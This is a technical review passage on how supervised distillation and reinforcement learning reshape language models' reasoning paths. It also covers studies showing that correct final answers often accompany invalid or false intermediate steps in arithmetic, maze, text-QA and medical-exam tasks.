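The researchers set $\beta$ to 2, which gives $R$ more weight, and averaged the scores from both directions. With $P$ = 0.8 and $R$ = 0.5, chrF is 0.54 in one direction and 0.71 in the other, which averages to about 63 on a scale of 100. The program merged the most similar traces first, then merged groups by the average similarity between their members, and stopped at a threshold of 60. Each remaining cluster counted as one path.

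Matsutani and colleagues plotted the average number of correct clusters against the average number of incorrect ones. RL sharply reduced the incorrect clusters, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. SFT increased the correct clusters but left many incorrect ones. RL also removed some correct clusters, which would explain why base models catch up with RL models on pass@k when k is large. The researchers conclude that SFT followed by RL works well because SFT adds correct paths and RL then removes wrong ones.

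The pattern had exceptions. At 14B, RL after SFT barely changed the counts on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and it did not improve accuracy on them either. AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B, which was also trained with both SFT and RL, had fewer correct clusters than its base model on AMC 2023. The 7B models did show the usual pattern on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

### How training spreads or concentrates the steps

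The same researchers also looked at individual steps. A program split the traces into sentences, converted each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and sorted the vectors from all four models into 2,000 groups. Each group became a node in a graph, and each trace became a walk from node to node. When the researchers ranked the nodes by how often a model visited them, the frequency $X$ at rank $R$ fell roughly exponentially:

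$$X(R) \propto 10^{-\beta R}$$

Here $\beta$ is the decay rate, unrelated to the weight in chrF. RL made it about 2.5 times as large, and SFT cut it to about a third. If $\beta$ is 0.002 for a base model, frequency falls tenfold over 500 ranks. The same fall would take 200 ranks after RL and 1,500 after SFT. RL therefore concentrates a model's traces on fewer kinds of step, while SFT spreads them over more. Both changes kept the same direction when the researchers varied the number of groups, the distance measure and the program that produced the vectors.

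RL largely kept the set of steps that a model already used, whereas SFT changed it considerably. This fits the idea that distillation adds new steps and RL reweights existing ones. But each graph combines correct and incorrect traces, so a flatter curve does not show that wrong steps survived. Distilled models also write much longer traces with more commentary, and the commentary can spread their sentences over more nodes. One node, for example, consists of remarks such as "Wow, this is getting messy".

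### Why copying leaves wrong paths in place

A simplified model of training shows how SFT and RL could have these different effects. Treat each solution path as a single option with a score $s_i$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a training trace follows path $c$, SFT minimises $-\log P_c$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

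$$\Delta s_c = \eta\,(1-P_c), \qquad \Delta s_j = -\eta\,P_j \quad \text{for every other path } j$$

The copied path gains, and every other path loses in proportion to its current probability. These expressions don't depend on correctness, so a correct path that the teacher did not use loses exactly as much as an equally probable wrong one.

In RL the model samples a path $w$ from its own distribution, and the advantage $A$ multiplies the same update:

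$$\Delta s_w = \eta A\,(1-P_w), \qquad \Delta s_j = -\eta A\,P_j$$

A wrong answer normally has a negative advantage, so training lowers the score of the sampled path and raises the scores of the others. Some of those are wrong too, but training will penalise them when the model samples them later, so the most common mistakes are penalised most often.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for single tokens. Rewarding a correct sample lowers the probability of every alternative token, including those that would have led to another correct solution. Penalising a wrong sample shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model.

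Enough SFT could push the probability of every wrong path on a training problem towards zero, because the loss keeps falling until the target trace has a probability of 1. A new problem has no target trace, so the student's old methods become less likely there only if the training generalises. SFT never uses those methods as examples of what to avoid. RL also has to generalise, but it trains the model against its own mistakes, which are likely to recur on new problems.

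In real models, solution paths share tokens and parameters, so training on a trace that opens by choosing coordinates can also make other traces with the same opening more likely, including wrong ones. The softmax model omits this effect because it gives each path a separate score.

### A numerical example

Suppose a base model has two correct paths, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.20, and three wrong ones, D, E and F. The teacher's path, C, is also correct, but the base model almost never samples it.

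| Path | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct, copied) | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| A (correct) | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| B (correct) | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| D (wrong) | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| E (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| F (wrong) | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.832 | 0.996 | 0.99999999 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, SFT in this example raises only the score of C, which multiplies the probability of every other path by 0.625. RL then multiplies the probability of each correct path by 1.8 and divides that of each wrong path by 5. Real training would change the probabilities less evenly.

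SFT has more than doubled pass@1, but all three wrong paths remain, and D still accounts for three samples in ten. The total probability of the base model's own correct paths has also fallen, from 0.20 to 0.125. Pass@8 barely reflects the remaining errors, since it is already $1 - 0.5^8$, or 0.996. Even after RL, a set of eight samples contains at least one wrong solution with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 0.57.

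The example suggests that surviving wrong paths don't fully explain the pseudo reasoning that Chen, Tu and colleagues observed in vision-language models, although Matsutani and colleagues say that these paths account for it precisely. In the example, copying a correct path can only raise accuracy, because the wrong paths lose probability to it. Surviving wrong paths can explain why a student's score stays below 100%, but the vision-language students scored lower after SFT than before it, so training must have made some wrong or unfinished responses more likely.

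### Doubts about the cluster counts

The example also shows that a cluster count is a poor measure of probability. In 256 samples, D, E and F would almost certainly all appear before and after SFT. After RL, even F would still appear with probability $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 0.92. The count would most likely be three at every stage, even though the wrong paths' combined share fell from 0.80 to 0.10. The count could therefore stay the same after SFT even if the number of wrong answers fell sharply.

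Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two traces use the same argument. On a geometry problem from AIME 2024, two traces from the 7B RL model use almost identical words, and both apply the same false formula to a point on a circle and get 157 instead of 113. Two wrong traces from the distilled 7B model have a similarity of only 29.56, although both begin with the equal tangents, then move on to the power of a point and coordinates. The program would merge the RL traces but probably keep the distilled ones apart, even if both went on to make the same mistake.

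If most pairs of distilled traces are this dissimilar, nearly every sample forms its own cluster. The number of correct clusters then approaches the number of correct samples, so it rises with accuracy. Suppose a base model's 200 wrong samples form 120 clusters, and the student has only 120 wrong samples, each in its own cluster. The cluster count would stay at 120, as if SFT had preserved every wrong path, even though the number of wrong answers fell by 40%. Matsutani and colleagues found the same pattern with other thresholds and with BLEU, a word-based measure, but these variations still compare wording.

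The program also grouped each model's traces separately. The results show that distilled students produce a variety of wrong solutions, but they don't show that these mistakes carried over from the base model. Some of the solutions may be unfinished rather than mistaken, because the researchers stopped responses at 16,000 tokens and long traces can exceed that limit.

The models also differ in their training data because different developers trained them for different purposes. As a partial check, Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on s1K-1.1, a small dataset, with one trace per problem. The number of correct clusters rose again. The result is therefore less likely to depend on DeepSeek's much larger dataset, but the SFT and RL models still had not trained on the same problems.

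Together, the counts are good evidence that the student still produces many wrong solutions after SFT on correct traces, but weaker evidence that particular wrong methods survive.

### Adding the missing penalty

If wrong paths survive because nothing penalises them, penalising them should help, even without rewarding correct ones. Zhu and colleagues tested this by separating rewards from penalties in RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems, drawing eight samples for each. One version learned only from rewards for its correct samples, and another only from penalties for its wrong ones.

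Learning from correct samples alone improved pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's for k above 8. Learning from wrong samples alone raised pass@1 by a similar amount and kept pass@k at or above the untrained model's level up to k = 256. The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Rewarding correct samples did not help, while penalising wrong ones brought pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with that mode on.

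These results support the idea that the penalty accounts for much of RL's effect. They are weaker evidence about distillation, because the version that learned from correct samples was trained on its own outputs. That training could only narrow its range of solutions, whereas a teacher's traces can add new ones.

*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other problem with copying expert solutions, which is that the student loses its own correct paths. During SFT, the student samples solutions and trains on the correct ones alongside the expert's. The better it already does on a problem, the less weight the expert's solution receives. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.5% on six mathematics benchmarks after ordinary SFT and 27.7% with this method. The method still reached 25.1% without the student's own samples, so most of the gain came from other changes to the loss. It uses wrong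 samples only to estimate difficulty and doesn't directly penalize them.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, add a penalty without checking any answers. The student solves a problem and then writes an instruction that would provoke a plausible mistake, such as a description of a careless student who skips a certain check. A frozen copy of the original model then assigns each token of the solution two probabilities, $p_{\text{neg}}$ with the instruction in view and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it. With $p_\theta$ as the current student's probability, the loss for one token is

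$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{neg}} - p_{\text{ref}})}{2 - p_\theta} + \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}} \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}$$

The first term penalises tokens that the careless instruction makes more likely. Suppose the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.50, and the student also gives it 0.30. The penalty is 0.20 / 1.70, or about 0.12, and training reduces this penalty by making the token less likely. A comma with a probability of 0.99 both with and without the instruction receives no penalty. The second term, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01, keeps the student close to the original model.

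Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched off. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7B model, 7.5 for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 8B model. Pass@8 rose by 7.2, 8.3 and 9.7 points respectively, so the models did not lose variety. A comparison method, in which the student imitates a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution, raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

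The gains are substantial, but the experiment tests the missing-penalty explanation only indirectly, because the method never establishes that a penalised token belongs to a wrong path. When Pei and colleagues replaced the careless instruction with an unrelated Wikipedia passage, the method worked nearly as well, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from avoiding specific flaws. The Wikipedia result is also in tension with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites that finding as a reason to train on plausible mistakes.

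The training may instead have brought back some of the long reasoning that the researchers had switched off. Words such as "wait" became about twice as frequent in the 4B model's responses, and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 23.8% to 35.8%. With long reasoning switched on, the model already scored 75.8% before this training. A more direct test would be to train a newly distilled student only by penalising its own wrong solutions, and to measure how often each wrong method appeared before and after.

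### More attempts within one trace

A student can also follow several paths within a single trace. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert traces into trees. The root is the problem, each node is a partial solution, and each leaf is an attempt at a full solution, even if the model abandoned it. A second pass records the order of the moves and labels each one as calculation, verification or backtracking. The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. Human reviewers accepted about 80% of the trees from a first extraction on MATH problems, so small differences in these measures may be noise.

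The researchers compared Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to the versions DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They tested the models on the 500 MATH problems and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The distilled models tried more solutions and checked and backtracked more, but their success rate per attempt was often lower. The distilled models could do worse than the original models on MATH and better on the Game of 24.

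Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the Game of 24 rewarding exploration and MATH rewarding accuracy per attempt. Extra attempts can help because they raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, that chance is 36% with two attempts and 74% with six. In the Game of 24, the model can recognise a success by doing the arithmetic, but in many MATH problems it has no such check, and every further wrong attempt adds an answer it might settle on.

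A low success rate does not by itself mean that the student reasons badly, because recognising and abandoning wrong attempts is an ordinary part of a search. The comparison on MATH may also be flawed, because the models always chose the most probable next token, a setting that DeepSeek had found makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more.

On MATH problems, the 14-billion-parameter student adopted the checking and backtracking habits of its teacher, R1, more than R1's way of breaking a problem down. Its similarity to R1 in the pattern of moves rose from 0.77 to 0.88, while similarity in the shape of the solution tree hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. On the Game of 24, similarity rose more for the tree, from 0.36 to 0.43, than for the moves, from 0.87 to 0.91.

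RL can either narrow or widen the search within a trace. In separate runs by Zeng and colleagues, it raised the success rate on both MATH and the Game of 24, but successive attempts within a trace became more similar on MATH and less similar on the Game of 24. A model can therefore become more consistent across samples while exploring more widely within each one.

### Choosing a student for further RL

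Wrong paths that survive SFT matter less if RL follows, provided that the student also samples correct ones. Imagine two students that both score 50% at pass@1. The first always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the second solves each problem in half of its samples. GRPO cannot improve the first, because all its samples for a given problem earn the same reward. The second samples both wrong and correct paths on every problem, so RL can strengthen the correct ones. Pass@64 distinguishes the two students, at 50% for the first and almost 100% for the second.

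In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether pass@64 after SFT predicts accuracy after RL. They fine-tuned two instruction-trained models on long traces in many ways, applied GRPO to each resulting model, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy after RL, where 1 means the models were ranked in the same order.

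| Student | What varied during SFT | SFT pass@1 | SFT pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 predicted the order better in every case, but the exact score was harder to predict. When the number of examples and passes varied, pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation for Mistral, while the loss on unseen traces explained 79%. Kang and colleagues excluded a third model, Qwen3-4B, because its accuracy after RL was nearly the same whichever SFT it had received.

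A developer who picks the student with the fewest wrong answers after SFT could pick the worse starting point for RL. Mistral's pass@1 was higher after SFT on the shortest traces than after SFT on a random selection, but its score after RL was lower. Repeating the same data also kept improving Mistral's SFT score for up to four passes, while its score after RL stopped improving after two.

Kang and colleagues did not count paths, so their results fit the account of surviving paths but do not confirm it. Pass@64 and the cluster counts also give credit for any correct final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so over many samples a false argument will sometimes produce the right answer. Some of the "correct" paths that a student gains from SFT may therefore contain false steps, and finding out how many would require checking the steps themselves.

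## Correct answers with invalid steps in problems a program can check

Because final answers alone do not establish whether a model's steps are valid, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends structured traces that software can check.

The program that generates a synthetic problem also stores the computation behind it, so a second program can check exactly whether each step a model writes matches the step the problem requires. The drawback is that the task is narrow and artificial. Three studies took this approach, or something close to it, with arithmetic, mazes and questions about short texts. The studies are not independent of one another, because Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who argues against reading intermediate tokens as thoughts, is an author of all three.

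### The manatee problem

The arithmetic study uses iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, explain it with a problem that amounts to this:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the intestine).
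- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

How many organs does each salt marsh contain? The solver has to ignore the walruses and work out two totals that the problem never states. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the solver divides each result by 23 and keeps the remainder. The reference trace gives every quantity a one-letter name:

| Name | Quantity | Quantities it depends on | Working |
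|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | None | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q and w | 21 + 18 = 39, remainder 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A and m | 21 × 16 = 336, remainder 14 |

The third column describes the dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. A problem's difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer, which is five for this problem.

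The checking program reads a model's trace and makes four checks:

1. The trace defines every name before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model computes the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. The sum is still 16 because A and Q are both 21, so the step passes the arithmetic check. It fails the dependency check because it adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee.

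The program can be stricter than the ordinary idea of a valid step. In this example, the problem says that Q equals A, so a careful solver could justify the substitution. The program is also too lenient, because it doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one trace, the model had to multiply the number of each kind of animal by its number of bones. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bone count and the number of lizards by the crocodile's. The trace passed because the step used the right six quantities, but the answer was 22 instead of 20.

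### Invalid traces behind correct answers

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They trained the main model only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, including levels harder than those in its training data.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
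|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid trace | 4,027 | 3,154 | 1,626 |
| Correct answer, invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Wrong answer, valid trace | 20 | 132 | 109 |
| Wrong answer, invalid trace | 29 | 554 | 1,611 |
| Answer accuracy | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

On familiar problems, a correct answer almost guarantees a valid trace, but this link weakens as problems move away from the training data. At 23 operations, 68% of correct answers have a valid trace, compared with 6% of wrong ones. A correct answer at this level still makes a valid trace more likely, but nearly a third of correct answers follow an invalid one.

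A reader who saw only the trace would miss many of these failures. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 384 (51%) pass every syntax and arithmetic check and fail only when compared with the problem, nearly always because a step uses the wrong inputs. Most of the rest do not parse, for example because the model defined a lowercase u and then wrote a capital U. None of the 750 fails because of an arithmetic error.

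The answers were still correct despite these errors for several reasons. In 234 traces, the wrong input or the result of the step had the right value anyway, as in the manatee example. In 119, a wrong value was later multiplied by zero. In 20, the wrong value reached the last steps and made no difference. In one of these, the answer was 9 times the difference between a total and a number 5 larger than the total. The model computed the total as 15 instead of 6, but the difference was 5 either way.

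Some of these failures are more serious than others. If all 234 traces with matching values counted as valid, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace would fall from 31.6% to 21.7%. Only about 6% of correct answers have a trace that parses but contains a wrong value. Zeros are also unusually common in iGSM, because anything multiplied by zero becomes zero, and a program that always answered 0 would score about 15%. The 31.6% is therefore specific to this task and this checker. The rise from 0.5% is the more general finding, because the same checker produced both numbers.

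The share of correct answers with a valid trace stayed between 68% and 71% in all three runs, including one with twice as much training. Accuracy was less stable. A second run of the same training reached only 47.3% at 23 operations, and Puduppully and colleagues treat differences of about ten points between models as noise. Their models also did worse than the original ones. Counting only answers with valid traces, their main model reached 39.7% at 23 operations, compared with the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues had reported.

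### Training on swapped and shuffled traces

In the same study, Puduppully and colleagues tested whether the traces have to make sense for training to work. For one model, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem and kept the correct answer. For others, they shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences into a single unreadable block and left the later sentences intact. They trained another model to give the answer with no trace.

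| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
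| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly but never wrote a valid trace. In one problem, each bass has 11 of one type of bone, each shark has the same number of another type, and the question is how many bones a shark has. The model wrote three lines setting the amounts of canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings to zero, then gave the correct answer, 11.

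This result is less surprising than it sounds, because nearly half of the familiar test problems need four operations or fewer, and the model that wrote no trace solved all of those. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, higher than the swapped model's. The swapped model wrote a trace but had to find the answer some other way, which worked for short problems and failed for long ones. Accuracy fell from 82% at seven operations to 30% at eleven, and beyond the training range it was close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering 0.

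The shuffled traces were more useful. With the first 10% of sentences shuffled, the model matched the one trained on valid traces at every level, although no trace passed the check. The shuffled sentences made up 21% of the tokens. Most of each trace remained readable, but the program rejects a whole trace if even one block is unreadable.

The block can still hold useful results. One model trained with 30% shuffling wrote a block of jumbled names and symbols that included the numbers 22, 15, 14 and 13. Its first readable sentence then correctly used the value 13. The calculation adds 15 to 22 and then 22 to the result, modulo 23, and every number in it appears in the block. On another problem, the model used a 5 from the block where it needed 19, and the mistake carried through to the answer. On problems with 15 operations, this model scored 75%, against 25% for the model without traces.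 The text therefore helped the model reach the answer, even though no reader could have followed the first part as an argument.

### Short solutions and planning

Ye and colleagues found that iGSM models compute only the quantities a question needs and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces also computed only those quantities. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

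They also changed the question without changing the rest of the problem. In training, the question always concerns the last quantity in the chain, such as the organs per salt marsh. If someone asks for the salivary glands per manatee instead, the model no longer needs the two totals but tends to compute them anyway, though it almost never computes the walruses. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts.

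The extra steps come mostly from the original question, so the model has partly learned a habit of working towards the end of the chain. But about 90% or more of the correct traces left out every step the new question did not need, which a fixed habit cannot explain. The experiment shows that brief solutions are weak evidence of planning when the training traces are brief, but it does not show that the model never selects which steps to include.

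### Valid searches through a maze

The iGSM study builds on an earlier experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), in which models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's trace was a correct run of the algorithm.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell $n$ it computes

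$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the moves still needed. Here the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest $f$ and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. The trace has one entry for each cell added or closed. The checking program replays these entries and rejects the trace if, for example, the model enters a wall, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or closes one while a cell with a lower $f$ is waiting.

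A trace is invalid if the model did not run A* correctly. Here too, an invalid trace can be free of false statements, since a search that explores cells in a different order can still find a legal path without any false claim about the maze.

The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 50,000 mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They tested each model on 1,000 new mazes of that kind and 1,000 of each of four other kinds. The table shows the share of paths that were correct and, for the model trained on A* traces, the share of those correct paths that came after a valid trace.

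| Test mazes | No trace | A* traces | Valid traces among correct paths | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (familiar) | 4.0% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 2.1% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first search (long corridors) | 2.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Searchformer style (random walls) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

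As in iGSM, a correct answer is weaker evidence of a valid trace when the problem is unfamiliar. On the cave-like mazes, the model found about 25 correct paths, and only one of them followed a valid trace. A valid trace did not guarantee a correct path either. In the 2026 version of the paper, 8.2% of one model's responses contained a search that followed the rules of A* but a path that did not match the search.

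In iGSM, swapped traces were slightly worse than none, but here they raised accuracy on familiar mazes from 4.0% to 51.6%, and on caves they did ten times as well as the correct traces. The advantage persisted when the researchers changed the training mazes to the Searchformer style and repeated the training with a second random starting point. Stechly and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely but need not mean anything to a reader.

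Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the maze and iGSM results differ because the unfamiliar mazes have a new structure but the same size, while the harder iGSM arithmetic problems require a longer chain of dependent calculations. In their explanation, an irrelevant trace may give a model room to compute, but it cannot hold the intermediate results that a long chain needs.

A test on a larger, pretrained model weakens the case for meaningless traces. In the 2026 version, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on A* traces written in English sentences.

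| Test mazes | No trace | A* traces | Valid traces among correct paths | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (familiar) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first search | 78.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 0.7% |

Stechly and colleagues stress that swapped traces brought a large gain over the untuned model, which solved 1.3% of the familiar mazes. But fine-tuning on answers alone brought at least as large a gain on four of the five kinds of maze, so the swapped traces added almost nothing. Correct traces did help by 21 points on the mazes with long corridors, where every correct path followed a valid trace. But on the caves, two thirds of the correct paths followed an invalid trace, although the model had written flawless traces on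 familiar mazes.

### Questions about a short text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested a setting closer to ordinary distillation. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer questions about a text supplied with each question. They used rules to generate training traces that first classified the question and then quoted the relevant facts.

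One question lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For a second set of models, the researchers put a wrong category and a wrong fact in every training trace but kept the correct answer.

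The three datasets cover overlapping events (CoTemp), real Bing search queries (MARCO) and simple reasoning puzzles (bAbI). The middle columns give answer accuracy after each kind of training. For the models trained on correct traces, the last column gives the share of their correct traces that led to a wrong answer.

| Model and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Correct trace, wrong answer |
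|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% | 94.8% |
| Llama, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% | 93.1% |
| Qwen, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 4.5% |

Correct answers often came with incorrect traces. Llama trained on correct traces gave a correct answer with an incorrect trace on 25.7% of all CoTemp questions, 32.7% of MARCO questions and 71.5% of bAbI questions. It got both the trace and the answer right on only 22.6% of bAbI questions.

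Bhambri and colleagues conclude that training on incorrect traces gave better answers than training on correct ones. That holds for CoTemp but not for MARCO, and on bAbI the result differs between the two models. Models trained on incorrect traces also made fewer errors in their own traces than the researchers intended. On CoTemp, models trained to quote the wrong fact still quoted the right one 57% to 74% of the time.

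The test is also stricter than it looks, because a trace counts as correct only if it both names the right category and quotes the right facts. In one published example, Qwen called the relation "equal" instead of "during" but quoted the right fact about the museum. A reader would probably find that trace adequate. On CoTemp, the models quoted the right facts 79% of the time but chose the right category less than half the time, so labelling errors account for much of the measured invalidity. Solving a bAbI puzzle also doesn't require knowing that it belongs to the category "two-supporting-facts".

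Wrong answers after correct traces may have a similarly ordinary cause on MARCO, because quoting the right paragraph does not determine how the answer should be worded. The same models scored 0% and 1.7% on this dataset before fine-tuning, which suggests that the scoring depends heavily on the expected format. The study is good evidence that correct traces and correct answers do not always go together in fine-tuned models, but weaker evidence that the models' reasoning was bad, because the prescribed steps were often unnecessary for the answer.

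### What carries over to distilled models

A model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful computation. The iGSM model without traces solved 94% of problems with seven operations, so it could carry out several steps internally before writing its answer. In experiments cited by Puduppully and colleagues, Pfau and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with repeated filler tokens. Accuracy hardly fell on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but filler did not replace steps that depend on one another. None of the three studies establishes which written steps produced the answer.

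The models also differ from the distilled ones that prompted the charge of pseudo reasoning. The iGSM models and most of the maze models had no pretraining, and each learned a single task with a fixed format. Their training traces contained no corrections of earlier steps. A checker that rejects a trace at its first error would mark a long R1 trace as invalid even if the model later corrected the error. Puduppully and colleagues say that extrapolating directly to the most capable models is unwarranted.

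Some of the differences make the results more worrying for distillation. The iGSM and A* traces were correct at every step, whereas R1 traces filtered by their final answers can contain false ones. Training on such traces does less to teach a student to write valid ones. The pretrained Qwen3-8B is the closest of these models to a distilled student, and its traces went from perfect to mostly invalid when the mazes changed.

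It is harder to measure whether models fine-tuned on R1's traces behave the same way, because they write free text and no problem generator has stored the correct steps. Researchers have to rely on model judges and human experts, as they have done with medical questions.

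## Correct answers with false steps in medical reasoning

A trace on a medical question contains claims about symptoms, mechanisms and competing diagnoses. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a model judge and two clinicians to check such claims. Their study is the fullest comparison of a student model's steps before and after distillation on a natural task. After distillation, the student chose the right option more often, but a larger share of its steps contained a false claim.

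### How the audit worked

The questions came from MedQA-USMLE, a collection of four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, generated two traces for each of 10,178 training questions, and the researchers kept only traces that ended with the correct option. When the teacher failed five times in a row, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked for reasoning that led to that option. These answer-conditioned traces made up 870 of the 20,356 training traces, or 4.3%.

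The student was Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned it for three passes with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. Teacher and student both ran with their long-reasoning modes switched off, so their traces are short explanations with far less backtracking than R1's. The distilled student's traces are about seven steps long.

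The researchers then took one sampled trace for each of the 1,273 test questions and split it at numbered lines, or at paragraph breaks if it had no numbered list. The judge, Kimi-K2.6, saw the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step. The researchers told it to ignore tone, fluency and hedging, and to label the step correct, wrong or uncertain. A step with any false claim counted as wrong. The step error rate is the share of wrong steps among those labeled correct or wrong.

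This measures only part of trace validity, because a judge given one step at a time can detect a false statement but cannot check whether the step follows from earlier ones.

### What the judge and the clinicians found

| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single most probable response | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Accuracy, majority vote over 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
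| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | |
| Step error, model judge | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Step error where both students answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | |
| Step error, first clinician | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Step error, second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. A developer who looked only at the first three rows would conclude that the training had worked.

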